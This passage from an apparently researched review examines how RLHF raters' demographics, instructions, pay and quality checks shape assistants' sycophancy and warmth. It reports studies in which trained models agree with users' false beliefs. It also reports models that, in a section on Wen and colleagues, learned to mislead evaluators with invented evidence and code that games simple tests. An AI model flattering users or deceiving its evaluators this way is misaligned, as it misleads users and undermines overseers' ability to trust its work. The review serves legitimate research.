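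A developer can therefore change a model by changing the pool's demographics, but can't rely on demographics to capture the range of people's tastes. A pool with the right proportions of every group could still contain mostly people who like flattery. Orlikowski and colleagues, whose data covered only American raters, found that a rater's own past judgments are a much better guide to their tastes than demographics are. They did not test political views, which were among the characteristics that made a difference in Ali and colleagues' study.

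### How much raters share

Groups of raters barely differ on some questions. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues asked 550 raters which of two actions was preferable in everyday dilemmas. In one dilemma, a manager terrified of layoffs must decide whether to admit this fear to an equally frightened team. Ten people judged each of the 2,262 dilemmas, in which one action showed more empathy, assertiveness, impulsiveness or emotional control than the other.

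English and American raters both chose the assertive action 49% of the time and the empathetic action 42% of the time. Women and men were within two percentage points of each other on all four traits. The largest gap between age groups was on empathy, where raters aged 18 to 34 chose the empathetic action 47% of the time, compared with 41% for those aged 45 to 54.

The comparison covers nationality, age and gender, but not ethnicity or politics, and most of the raters were British or American. It also averages over many dilemmas, which could hide differences that cancel out. If women favoured confronting a colleague and men favoured confronting a neighbour, both groups could have the same assertiveness score. Still, one might have expected groups to differ in their judgments about how to treat other people.

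The same study found much less variety among AI models than among people. On dilemmas where human raters split evenly, a single model typically gave the same advice more than 90% of the time. When Taubenfeld and colleagues took one answer from each of ten models from different families, at least 83% of the answers agreed on average, even on the dilemmas that divided people most. If each developer's raters strongly influenced this kind of advice, we might expect more variety among the models. But the developers could have used similar groups of raters, or the models could have learned similar advice from similar text before any rater saw their answers.

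Other evidence suggests that people judge answers by fairly few qualities. In *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025) had GPT-4o suggest why voters preferred the winning answer in 18,319 choices from Chatbot Arena. It produced 4,469 different reasons. After the researchers grouped similar ones and removed rare categories, 21 categories covered more than 89% of them. Clarity appeared in 48% of the choices, thoroughness in 39%, accuracy in 29% and concision in 15%.

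GPT-4o's reasons are guesses, so the researchers asked 50 people to explain a sample of the same choices from a list of possible reasons. These people chose GPT-4o's reason more than 70% of the time and "other" about 8% of the time. But like GPT-4o, they were explaining choices made by voters who never gave their own reasons.

Two groups could care about the same 21 qualities and still consistently choose different answers, because they could give those qualities different weights. Thoroughness and concision, for example, are both on the list and often conflict. Vodrahalli and colleagues found that the weights varied by topic, with humour counting for more in the arts than in computing, but they did not compare groups of voters.

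Before talking to any model, most participants in PRISM's survey said it was important for a model to be factual, fluent and helpful, with average scores of 86 to 89 out of 100. They agreed less about how important it was for a model to align with their values, with an average score of 54 and answers spread across the scale. People may agree about tone more than one would expect, since the groups in PRISM hardly differed in their slight preference for less human-like openings.

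### What this means for deference

None of these studies directly tests whether raters' demographics affect deference. Ali and colleagues trained models on ratings from different groups but did not measure how readily those models agreed with users. Kirk and colleagues compared models that had already been trained. *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* varied the pool of raters and measured a form of deference, but its raters were simulated users who differed in what they wanted to hear, not in their demographics.

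Emotional awareness is a poor measure of deference. Ali and colleagues defined it for their raters as correctly identifying and considering the user's emotions, which an assistant can do while telling the user she is wrong. Their definition of sensitivity is closer to deference because it includes being encouraging, and an encouraging answer to a bad plan may be sycophantic. However, they did not train models to compare groups on sensitivity.

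Some of their prompts do involve deference. In one, the user asks why Australian women are so aggressive and stupid, and the model gives reasons instead of rejecting the premise. This answer is toxic, but it also defers to the user's stated view. Women rated answers as toxic and biased more often than men did, so training on women's ratings may have made the models challenge such premises more often. A lower toxicity score can't confirm this, because the score would also fall if the model just used fewer insults of its own.

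A small difference between groups of raters could produce very different assistants, even if neither group especially likes flattery. Suppose men and women differed about agreement with false beliefs as much as they did about toxicity, so that one group chose the agreeing answer 50% of the time and the other 45%. In the muscle example, training on the first group's choices would leave the assistant's agreement unchanged, while training on the second group's under strong pressure would almost eliminate it. But these percentages are based on judgments of toxicity, and the real gap between men and women on agreement could be zero.

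Researchers could begin measuring how different groups of raters affect a model's sycophancy without recruiting new raters. Ali and colleagues published their data, and the seven models were openly available, so others could retrain the models on each group's ratings and give them a standard sycophancy test. Finding no difference would prove little, because the ratings concern toxicity and emotional awareness in answers about gender. A stronger experiment would show every group the same pairs of answers, one endorsing a user's false belief and the other correcting it, and train a model on each group's choices. Researchers could score the models against known facts so that the result depends less on a judge's taste. They could also train models on random halves of the same group's choices to see how large a difference to expect by chance.

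## What raters are told and shown

A developer can change the preference data by changing the raters' instructions, without replacing any raters. Raters' own preferences about an assistant's manner are often weak, so an instruction can outweigh them even if it decides only a few comparisons.

Suppose raters left to themselves choose the warmer of two answers 48% of the time, a slight dislike of warmth like the one Cheng and colleagues found in *HUMT DUMT*. The developer then adds a line to the guidelines asking for warmth. If that line decides a share f of the comparisons and the raters' own taste decides the rest, then

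share of wins for the warmer answer = f + (1 − f) × 0.48.

The warmer answer wins more often than it loses once f passes about 4%, or one comparison in 25. When f is 10%, the warmer answer wins 53% of the time.

Training can then turn one word in a guideline into a disposition. Suppose half of the base policy's answers are warm and half are cool, with one score for all warm answers and another for all cool ones. At β = 10 in Shapira and colleagues' notation, training on the raters' own preferences would cut the share of warm answers to 31%. Training on the same raters' choices after they had read the extra line would raise it to 78%. These numbers are only illustrative, but InstructGPT's hedging may have developed this way after OpenAI told raters to reward epistemic humility.

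### Two early guidelines

OpenAI told InstructGPT's raters to put helpfulness ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness when they rated training data, but not when they did the final evaluations. The order matters when a user's request rests on a mistake, because an answer that goes along with the mistake may look more helpful than a more truthful one that corrects it.

Anthropic, by contrast, deliberately gave raters little instruction for HH-RLHF. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) quotes Anthropic's researchers as saying that they largely let crowdworkers use their own intuitions about what "helpfulness" and "harmfulness" meant. The researchers hoped that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would give about as good a return as a smaller, more carefully checked dataset. Raters understand "helpful" differently, so with loose instructions the assistant's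 manner depends more on who the raters are.

### OpenAI's guides in 2026

According to one of the guides Cox saw for OpenAI's current contractors, an excellent response shows an understanding of what the user intends, gives helpful and accurate assistance, and has a style that is "clear, natural and appropriately warm". The guides also show contractors training ChatGPT to be less sycophantic and not to present itself as human.

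Before they rate and critique the answers, the contractors have to summarise what they think the user is asking for, and this summary could matter a great deal for deference. If a contractor decides that the user with the cover letter wants reassurance, the flattering answer does what she asked, but if she wants the job, the better answer is the one that points out what the letter leaves out. The critique gives OpenAI a reason for the rating, which a choice between A and B alone doesn't.

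Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (2026) summarises Cox's reporting and lists "AI-speak", condescension, emojis and sycophancy among the faults contractors look for. ChatGPT is allowed to write "I found some information" but not "I know what that's like". Cox's follow-up article, *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (2026), also describes contractors checking that answers are not too sycophantic.

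These rules can be hard to satisfy together. People often comfort someone by saying "I know what that's like" or by agreeing with them, but the contractor has to reward warm answers that do neither. One reviewer complained that the rules keep changing and often clash, according to Tech Times UK. If OpenAI trains on ratings from before and after a change, it will combine judgments made by different standards.

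Tech Times UK reports that Project Lily's contractors also don't grade accuracy beyond flagging obvious mistakes. Other teams may do that work. A contractor can notice gushing without knowing the subject, but one who doesn't know whether muscle turns into fat can't tell whether an answer that agrees it does is sycophantic. Raters following these guides might therefore make an assistant less gushing without making it much better at correcting false beliefs.

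### What principles leave open

The word "appropriately" leaves the contractor to decide when warmth is called for. Buyl and colleagues call this "discretion" and compare it with that of judges, who must weigh conflicting legal principles. In their example, a user feels tired and can't concentrate. An assistant should be accurate, refer people to experts and avoid causing needless anxiety. Each of these goals is reasonable by itself, but a rater who puts calming the user first may prefer an answer that says the user is surely healthy, which a rater who puts accuracy first would reject.

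To measure how often this happens, the researchers took 21 principles from an earlier project, Collective Constitutional AI, and asked GPT-4o which of two answers each principle favoured, if either. They did this for pairs of answers from the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF and from PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset. In 15% to 20% of the pairs, at least two principles favoured different answers.

When the principles agreed on the better answer, raters for Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset chose the other one 28.9% of the time, and raters for PKU-SafeRLHF did so 14.4% of the time. Buyl and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, which seems too harsh. Anthropic's raters had never seen the 21 principles, and they may have had good reasons that were not on the list. GPT-4o could also have misread a principle, as the researchers acknowledge. The figures measure how often raters departed from one plausible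 rulebook, but not how often they were careless.

PKU-SafeRLHF also shows the effect of instructions more directly, because it records which answer was better overall, which was more helpful and which was safer. For each of these three judgments, the researchers ranked the principles by how often raters sided with them when principles conflicted. Compared with the overall ranking, the helpfulness ranking reversed the order of about 26% of pairs of principles, and the safety ranking about 32%. Some of these reversals must be noise, but reward models trained on the overall judgments reversed only about 16%, so changing the question seems to have had a real effect.

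A model doesn't necessarily learn the raters' priorities. On HH-RLHF, two reward models ordered 14% and 21% of the pairs the opposite way from the raters. For two assistants trained with such reward models, the figures were 44% and 71%, slightly higher than before that training. However, Buyl and colleagues measured the assistants' priorities by asking them to choose between two answers, and a model's choices may not match how it writes.

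Preference datasets usually record which answer a rater chose, but not why. Meta's Community Alignment dataset is a partial exception, since 44% of its annotations include an explanation in the rater's own words. Such explanations could show whether a rater chose a warm answer for its warmth or for its advice.

### What warmth does to accuracy

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested whether training a model to sound warmer also affects its grasp of the facts. They used five models, including GPT-4o and open models with 8 billion to 70 billion parameters. They took replies from real chatbot conversations, rewrote them in a warmer style while trying to keep the content the same, and trained each model to imitate the rewritten replies. No raters chose between answers, so the experiment tests the effects of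 learning a warm style, not how raters reward it.

The original and warm models answered questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. Some versions of the questions added a remark about the user's feelings, a false belief or both. The table shows how many more errors the warm models made than the originals.

| What the user's message contained | Extra errors by warm models, in percentage points |
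|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| The question and an emotion | 8.9 |
| The question and sadness in particular | 11.9 |
| The question and admiration or deference toward the model | 5.2 |
| The question and a false belief | 11.0 |
| The question, a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

Roughly a third of the 11 extra points for false beliefs is sycophancy. The rest is a general loss of accuracy, since the warm models made about 7 points more errors even when the user had stated no belief. The paper's abstract gives a larger increase in errors, 10 to 30 points, which probably reflects the harder versions of the questions.

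Ibrahim and colleagues ruled out several other explanations for the warm models' extra errors. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest one lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. They refused harmful requests about as often. They wrote shorter replies, but correcting for length reduced the 7.4-point gap only to 7.0. In the most informative check, the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style (direct, concise and unemotional). The cold models' error rates ranged from 13 points lower than the originals' to 3 points higher, depending on the model and the test. Retraining alone therefore can't account for the warm models' extra errors.

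A written instruction can have a similar effect without any training. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, an earlier version of the study, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) put the instructions for warmth into the system prompts of two of the original models. When the user stated a false belief, errors rose by up to 14 points in one model and 12 in the other, though the effect was generally smaller and less consistent than after training.

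The main weakness of these experiments is that the researchers' definition of warmth included validating language as well as empathy, informality and words such as "we". Training a model to validate people is a fairly direct way to make it agree with them. The results are therefore a warning about the usual combination of warm habits, but they don't show that kindness has to reduce accuracy. Microsoft AI asks for "warmth without sycophancy" in its style guide, and OpenAI's contractors also have to reward warmth and mark down sycophancy. A useful test would be to rewrite the same replies with sympathy but no validation and see whether errors still increase.

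### When an AI judge applies the guideline

An AI judge also has to interpret words such as "supportive". *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a paper from Meta, examines how a language model turns such values into detailed grading instructions. The researchers gave Claude Opus the name of a value and asked for a rubric, without mentioning sycophancy. Its rubric for supportiveness rewarded answers that "validate" the user's views and penalised those that "challenge the user's position". The rubric for social harmony rewarded answers that avoided contentious corrections "even when the user is factually wrong".

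Each value had two rubrics, one that emphasised it and one that favoured its opposite. The researchers used each rubric to train a separate copy of Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model with about 3 billion parameters, on 30,823 prompts from Arena and HH-RLHF. For every prompt, the model wrote a group of answers and an AI judge scored them. Training then pushed the model toward answers with a high value of

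advantage = (answer's score − group's average score) / standard deviation of the group's scores.

Dividing by the standard deviation can amplify the effect of a slight preference in the rubric. If four answers score 7, 7, 7 and 8, the last has an advantage of about 1.7, the same as if they had scored 2, 2, 2 and 10. So a judge that gives one extra point for validation can push the model toward it as hard as a judge that gives eight, if the answers don't differ in anything else the judge scores.

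After 1,000 training steps, the models trained to emphasise a value agreed inappropriately on 39.88% of the test questions, and those trained on the opposite rubrics on 36.93%, a gap of 2.95 percentage points. The gap was in the same direction for all 20 values and was largest for supportiveness, at about 6 points. A model trained with a neutral judge agreed inappropriately 37.89% of the time, so emphasising a value added only about 2 points to that rate. The gap between the models trained on emphasised and opposite rubrics was 0.34 points at step 10, 1.07 at step 250 and 1.66 at step 500, and it was still growing when training stopped.

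The researchers chose the 20 values to produce this effect, searching 3,602 values for those most likely to make a judge favour sycophantic answers. When they repeated the experiment with 20 values chosen at random, some of the gaps were positive and others negative. The experiment is good evidence that a pleasant-sounding rubric can make a model more sycophantic, but it doesn't show how often developers' rubrics do so. Developers can at least read a rubric before using it and easily spot a phrase like "validate their views", but if a human contractor takes "appropriately warm" to mean the same thing, there is no written record of that interpretation.

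### The answers on offer

Even a rater with clear instructions can choose only among the answers on the screen. To find out how much this restricts people, Zhang and colleagues compared the preferences of 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India with the answers of 21 models. The researchers wrote 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel recommendations or help with writing. Each participant saw 20 of them, translated where necessary, and picked one of four answers to each. One was an ordinary answer from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers prepared the other three, two expressing opposite values and one balanced.

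The main analysis covers two contrasts that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel drew from a worldwide survey. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones. The other is between "survival" values, which stress economic and physical security, and "self-expression" values, which stress individual autonomy. On each contrast, a chosen answer scores 0 if it favors the traditional or survival side, 1 if it favors the secular or self-expression side, and 0.5 if it is balanced. A person's score is the average over their chosen answers. An AI judge scored the models' own answers to the same prompts the same way.

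People in every country were spread widely around the middle, while the English answers of all 21 models clustered at the secular and self-expression end. Those answers matched the preferences of only 41% of people. The researchers counted a person as matched unless they were more traditional, or more concerned with security, than every model. The models leaned the same way but less strongly in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some moved toward traditional and survival values.

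The 41% figure may understate how satisfied people are with models. The main analysis leaves out every case where someone picked the ordinary Llama answer, so a person who was happy with that answer most of the time is scored on the few prompts where they weren't. The result also concerns values, and someone can dislike an answer's values but still find its travel tips useful.

For preference data, the problem is that the models' usual answers rarely give these people anything to choose. Developers normally produce the candidates by asking a model the same question several times. Suppose each answer has a probability s of expressing traditional values, independently of the others. The chance that a set of four contains at least one is

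coverage = 1 − (1 − s)⁴.

Zhang and colleagues found an average coverage of 15% for traditional values, which corresponds to a chance (s) of about 4% that a single answer is traditional. If s were the same for every prompt, a rater would need to read about 23 answers for a 60% chance of seeing a traditional one. Raising the temperature, which makes the model's choice of words more random, did not reliably help. It can produce four different wordings of the same secular advice.

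The researchers' solution is negatively correlated sampling, in which including one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. They ask one model to write all four answers at once and tell it that the answers should "represent diverse values". If a user writes about struggling with a loss, one answer might draw on faith and another on the idea that healing takes time. Coverage of traditional values rose from 15% to 60%, and coverage of survival values from 30% to 53%, although the instruction named neither. The models could evidently already write such answers, since a short prompt was enough to produce them.

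The variety also helped in training. Zhang and colleagues tried four ways of adapting a model to a particular set of values, including DPO. All four did poorly when the candidates were PRISM's original answers, even though those came from 21 different models, and substantially better when the candidates were negatively correlated answers from a single model asked for variety.

Asking for diverse values may not produce answers that differ in deference. Community Alignment used this sampling method, and about 70% of its comparisons were still ties in how far the answers agreed with the user. Independent sampling can also produce many ties when a model has a strong habit. If a base policy agrees with a false belief 90% of the time, only 18% of pairs will contain one answer that agrees and one that corrects. In the other 82%, raters can't express a preference about agreement, whatever they have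 been told to reward.

A developer could instead ask a model for one answer that supports the user's belief and one that corrects it, much as Shapira and colleagues did to test reward models. The rater would then have to choose between agreement and correction in every pair. The two answers would have to be equally long, clear and polite, because otherwise a rater who chose the supportive answer for its friendlier tone would seem to prefer agreement.

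## Pay, quality checks and unreliable answers

Raters may not report what they think, even with clear instructions and a good choice of answers. Most are paid to rate and must satisfy whoever checks their work to keep the job.

### What the job rewards

Pay per task rewards speed. If each comparison pays $1, a rater who decides in one minute earns $60 an hour, and one who spends three minutes checking facts earns $20. Hourly pay removes this incentive, unless the vendor also sets time limits or drops slow workers. A hurried rater can quickly see that an answer is long, tidy and confident, but may miss a factual error, such as a false claim about muscle and fat.

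Pay rates vary widely. Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’* reported that some contractors earned as little as $14 an hour for quickly reviewing answers from Bard, Google's earlier chatbot. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026) ("Their new job is to teach AI to replace them"), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, follows a writer, under the pseudonym Katya, who saw an advertisement for copywriting at $45 an hour or more. It led to the website of Mercor, a data vendor, which looked so suspicious that she closed the page. A few weeks later, still out of work, she accepted an invitation to apply to Mercor, which required her to install monitoring software. Her first project stopped after two days and was later cancelled. Her next offer was to judge chatbot conversations, including whether the tone was suitable. The offer came on a Sunday evening,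 the training call was 45 minutes after she signed the contract, and she worked until she had to sleep.

Many remote workers in Europe and the United States are not paid for training, meetings or breaks, according to AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*. In the Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, American raters complain of time pressure, unclear evaluation metrics and sudden loss of access to work. Koebler (2026), in *'AI Is African Intelligence'*, reports on underpaid Kenyan data workers who have formed an association to fight for better conditions. These accounts come from people who chose to speak out, so they don't show how common such conditions are, but they suggest why a rater might be reluctant to give an answer that a reviewer could mark as wrong.

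### Why it pays to agree

Vendors can't look up which of two cover-letter reviews is better. To check a rater's work, they can compare the rater's choices with those of colleagues or staff, or include some questions whose answers they already know.

Suppose a vendor pays a $1 bonus whenever a rater's choice matches that of a randomly chosen colleague. One rater prefers the critical review of the cover letter, B, but she expects 60% of her colleagues to choose the flattering one, A. Her expected bonus is 40 cents if she honestly reports B and 60 cents if she reports A. The gap widens if the vendor compares her with the majority of five colleagues, because A will win that vote about 68% of the time. A comparison with staff also rewards her for matching their choice instead of reporting her own, if she can guess what they would choose.

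This could distort the data a great deal. In the muscle example, 55% of raters prefer the answer that agrees with the user's false belief. If half of the remaining 45% report the answer they expect most raters to choose instead of their own preference, 77.5% of the recorded choices will favor agreement. The score difference rises from 0.20 to 1.24. In Shapira and colleagues' notation, where a larger β means stronger pressure, training at β = 1 then raises the assistant's agreement from 30% to 60%, instead of 34%. The vendor's quality statistics also improve, because two raters make the same choice about 65% of the time, up from 51%.

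These numbers are invented, and real raters may not know what their colleagues will choose. But vendors who give feedback on rejected work help raters learn this.

### A payment rule for honest rankings

Peer prediction is the study of how to pay people for honest reports when nobody can check them against the truth. In *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) propose a rule for people who rank several items. They name human feedback for language models as one use.

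Each rater ranks the same answers. The rule splits each ranking into pairs and gives the rater a point for every pair that a colleague put in the same order and takes one away for every pair in the opposite order. Four answers make six pairs. If one rater's order is A, B, C, D and a colleague's is A, C, B, D, they agree on five pairs and disagree on one, so each scores 4. In general,

score = number of pairs − 2 × number of pairs ordered differently,

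added up over all colleagues.

This rule still rewards agreement, and it relies on three assumptions to make raters honest. The first is that the answers have a real order of quality, which is the same for everyone. The second is that a rater has no reason, before reading the answers, to expect any particular one to be better. The third is that each rater, though fallible, is more likely to see two answers in their true order than in the reverse order.

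Suppose each rater picks the better of two answers 70% of the time. A rater who prefers answer A to answer B can then be 70% sure that A is better. The chance that a colleague also prefers A is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 58%. Her own opinion is therefore her best clue to what others will say, and if she is paid for agreeing with them, she can expect to earn more by reporting it honestly.

The second assumption fails if raters know which kind of answer usually wins. Suppose a rater believes, before reading, that the longer answer has an 80% chance of being the better one, but after reading both she prefers the shorter. By the same arithmetic, a colleague will still choose the longer one 55% of the time, so she earns more by choosing it too, against her own opinion. Chen, Feng and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with what they call cheap signals, such as the authors' universities when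 ranking academic papers. Raters could use length and neat formatting in the same way when comparing answers.

The first assumption matters most for minority judgments. The theory allows raters to differ in accuracy but not in what they want. Suppose 30% of a pool firmly prefer blunt answers and know they are outnumbered. When one of them honestly compares a blunt answer with a warm one, she will match a randomly chosen colleague only 30% of the time, so she would earn more under the rule by choosing the warm answer.

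Where the assumptions hold, the new rule offers a stronger guarantee than earlier ones, which mostly ensured only that honesty gives the highest average score. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (Zhang, Pennock and Xu, 2025) points out that this is enough only if people value every extra point equally, and a rater who loses her job below a certain score doesn't. Under the new rule, honesty gives her at least as good a chance of reaching any given score as lying does, provided that her colleagues are honest. Raters could still cheat together, for example by all ranking the answers in the order shown. Shuffling the answers separately for each rater counters this.

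The researchers tested the rule on simulated raters and on a public dataset of people's sushi rankings. In the simulations, honest raters earned more across the whole range of payments. With sushi, where tastes differ, people's actual rankings would usually have earned more than random ones, but not at every level of pay. Nobody in these tests was paid by the rule, so the tests don't show how raters would respond to it.

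An earlier rule, from *Carrot and Stick* (Chen, Feng and Yu, 2024), suits raters who judge only one pair each. A rater who prefers answer A to answer B gains if one colleague prefers a third answer, C, to B, and loses if another colleague prefers C to A. If A really is better than B, C should beat B more often than it beats A. This rule also assumes that raters share an order of quality.

### Questions with known answers

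A vendor can instead mix in check questions, also called golden questions, and pay a bonus to raters who do well on them. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) analyses a contract with base pay and a bonus for passing. Adding questions would quickly make the test almost perfectly accurate if raters' effort were fixed, but as the test becomes more accurate, raters can safely reduce their effort until they are only just good enough to pass. The developer's loss from not seeing their effort therefore shrinks slowly, roughly in proportion to 1/√(n log n) for n questions. Going from 100 questions to 400 cuts it by only a little more than half.

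Check questions should have clear answers and look like ordinary questions. Liu and colleagues suggest using pairs of answers on which an existing reward model is most confident. On most of the six preference datasets they tried, the model matched human choices more than 90% of the time on the tenth of pairs where it was most confident. In an experiment with 90 raters, these questions separated accurate raters from inaccurate ones better than obvious checks such as "Please select the first option". This comparison shows that check questions can identify careful raters, but it doesn't show that a bonus makes raters more careful.

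Choosing the questions this way could also skew an assistant's manner. If the reward model wrongly favours long or agreeable answers with high confidence, raters will have to favour them too to earn the bonus. Liu and colleagues recommend that human experts review the selection, which would help only if the experts don't have the same bias.

One way to check raters without knowing the correct answer is to show them the same pair of answers twice and see whether they make the same choice. Someone who always prefers the blunt answer would pass this check, even if few colleagues agreed. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) analyses this kind of self-consistency check alongside checks by experts.

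### Raters who want to change the model

Some raters might care more about the finished model than about their pay. Suppose five raters say how warm an assistant should be on a scale from 0 to 10, and the developer uses the average. They actually want 4, 6, 7, 8 and 10, which average 7. If the first rater claims to want 0, the average falls to 6.2, closer to the 4 he wants. The median, or middle value, is 7 either way.

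*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) proves that a single rater who lies strategically can, in the worst case, make one existing training method perform almost arbitrarily badly. But with k raters, any method that never rewards lying can, in the worst case, achieve only 1/k of the best possible average satisfaction. The paper avoids this limit with extra assumptions and a method based on medians, which leaves only a small incentive to lie. These results are mathematical and don't measure how often raters lie strategically.

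A contractor who has worked on models for several companies told Cox that he or she had either chosen answers at random or deliberately picked the worst one. Random choices weaken strong preferences more than slight ones. If raters make a fifth of their choices at random, a 90% preference for a correct answer appears in the data as 82%, and the resulting score difference shrinks by almost a third. A 55% preference for a flattering answer becomes 54%, and its score difference shrinks by only a fifth.

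### Raters who let an AI decide

In September 2026, Cox reported that companies supplying contractors to OpenAI had dismissed several people for using AI to do their work. He had spoken to three contractors and obtained internal documents. According to one document, the projects could include more than 10,000 people. One contractor called using AI "pretty much the one thing that will get you kicked off ASAP" and said that many had been caught. Another admitted using AI and shared what appeared to be a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of the work. Mercor, which employed two of the contractors, told Cox that its contracts forbid this and that it immediately removes anyone it catches.

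OpenAI's contractors also review one another's work. The documents tell reviewers not to use AI detectors, which are unreliable, and not to explain their suspicions, because this would help people hide their use of AI. Reviewers look for repeated words, punctuation typical of AI and very fast work. These signs are ambiguous, since some people write that way or work quickly. Reviewers are not allowed to use AI, even for grammar or translation.

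An AI that rates answers could pass its preferences on to the next model. Suppose people like plain answers and answers in ChatGPT's usual style equally, while a chatbot picks ChatGPT's style 70% of the time. If raters secretly have the chatbot judge one comparison in ten, that style wins 52% of all comparisons. Strong training pressure (β = 10 in Shapira and colleagues' notation) then multiplies the odds of that style by (52/48)¹⁰, or about 2.2, which raises its share of the assistant's answers from 50% to 69%. If the developer starts the next round from that assistant and raters do the same again, the share reaches 83%. Contractors who have an AI write their critiques could pass on its style more directly if the developer trains on those critiques.

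The loop is plausible, but Cox's report doesn't measure it. In MultiPref, GPT-4 Turbo favoured long, structured answers only slightly more than crowdworkers did, so the effect on those traits might be small. Nobody outside the companies knows how many AI-made ratings the reviewers missed. Developers who openly use AI judges face the same risk, but they know which ratings came from a machine and can test the judge for bias.

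### When wrong answers become more convincing

Honest, well-paid raters can still approve wrong answers. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training makes a model's mistakes harder for people to notice. One model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice, while another wrote programs. Thirty-five people hired through Upwork had three minutes to judge each argument, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program.

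The reading model was trained in two ways, once with a reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes and once with a reward model trained on the judgments of people who assessed similar arguments without a time limit. The programming model received a reward for passing the two simplest tests for each problem.

| Task and source of the reward | Wrong answers people approved, before training | After training | All judgments that were mistaken, before | After |
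|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Reading, unhurried judges | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

After training, evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the models' answers, but the share of correct answers barely rose. The reading models learned to argue more consistently and to invent more believable evidence. The programming model wrote tangled code that passed the evaluators' quick tests but failed the full set.

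Paying raters for accuracy doesn't help much when they can't tell which answer is accurate. On the reading task, the evaluators earned $3 for a correct judgment and $1.50 for a mistaken one. At the highest error rate in the table, this averages $2.12 per judgment, less than the $2.25 they could have expected from tossing a coin. They were making an effort, since they used the full three minutes.

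All the evaluators had a time limit, so the experiment can't show how much the limits mattered. The limits also applied only to the final test. The second reading model learned from judgments made without a time limit, yet its wrong answers became more convincing too. When Wen and colleagues rewarded models for being correct, the models misled people far less often.

A confident tone doesn't affect an automatic test, but a model can still exploit the test. The programming model's reward was already automatic, and the two easy tests behind it were as open to exploitation as a hurried person. Both models in the experiment had about 7 billion parameters, and the experiment measured how persuasive they were when wrong, not how readily they agreed with a user.

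### Ratings without a settled opinion

A rater may also have no opinion to report. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) draws on sixty years of survey research, which has found that people often answer questions they have never thought about. The researchers searched PRISM for cases where one person gave scores at least 15 points apart, on a 100-point scale, to identical answers from the same model to the same prompt. They found 44 and sorted them into four types.

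| Type of response | Meaning | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The rater has no real preference | A routine reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 | 25 |
| Constructed preference | The rater forms a view on the spot, and it depends on what comes to mind | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 | 14 |
| Measurement artifact | The task or the rater's attention failed | A reply that only repeated the prompt scored 47 and 1 | 4 |
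| Genuine preference | The rater has a real view, though it may not be firm | A reply agreeing with a political statement scored 63 and 85 | 1 |

These counts cover only ratings already found to be inconsistent, so they don't mean that 57% of all ratings are non-attitudes. Of 683 pairs of nearly identical items scored by the same person, 136 (20%) had scores that differed by 15 points or more. PRISM's participants also saw several answers at once, so someone might score a greeting 100 beside three dull ones and much lower beside a better one. Their preference would be consistent even though their use of the scale had shifted.

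The second test used PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful it would be for an AI to answer various requests. Three pairs of requests asked for the same thing in different words. In 16.7% of cases, a rater's two scores differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help in overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version. But raters as a group also scored the first wording 15 points higher, so they may not have seen the two requests as equivalent. In four other pairs, a single researcher had judged one request to be clearly worse, and 7.9% of the paired ratings reversed that order by more than 15 points.

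Raters sometimes disagree because they interpret the question differently. Ghafouri and colleagues note that "helpful" may mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and practical to a third. The second rater might choose the flattering review of the cover letter, while the first chooses the critical one. Each could answer consistently, so a repeat test wouldn't reveal the problem. To find it, a developer would have to interview raters or ask about each meaning separately.

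### Unreliable or just unusual?

Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out the more inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6% of PluriHarms prompts. They got results like this by repeatedly drawing five raters per prompt. The 18.6% is hard to reconcile with their appendix, where verdicts changed on 17 prompts when only the more consistent half of the raters were used, and on 11 when only the less consistent half were. If the 18.6% combines both counts, there were about 150 prompts, and removing the inconsistent raters changed only about 11% of the verdicts.

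The measure of inconsistency is a bigger problem. The researchers took each rater's scores for different requests on one theme, such as privacy, and compared their spread with that of random sets of the same person's scores. They counted a wide spread as inconsistent. But they didn't ask anyone to rate the same request twice for this test, so a rater who thinks some privacy requests are harmless and others terrible could be counted as inconsistent just for paying attention to the differences.

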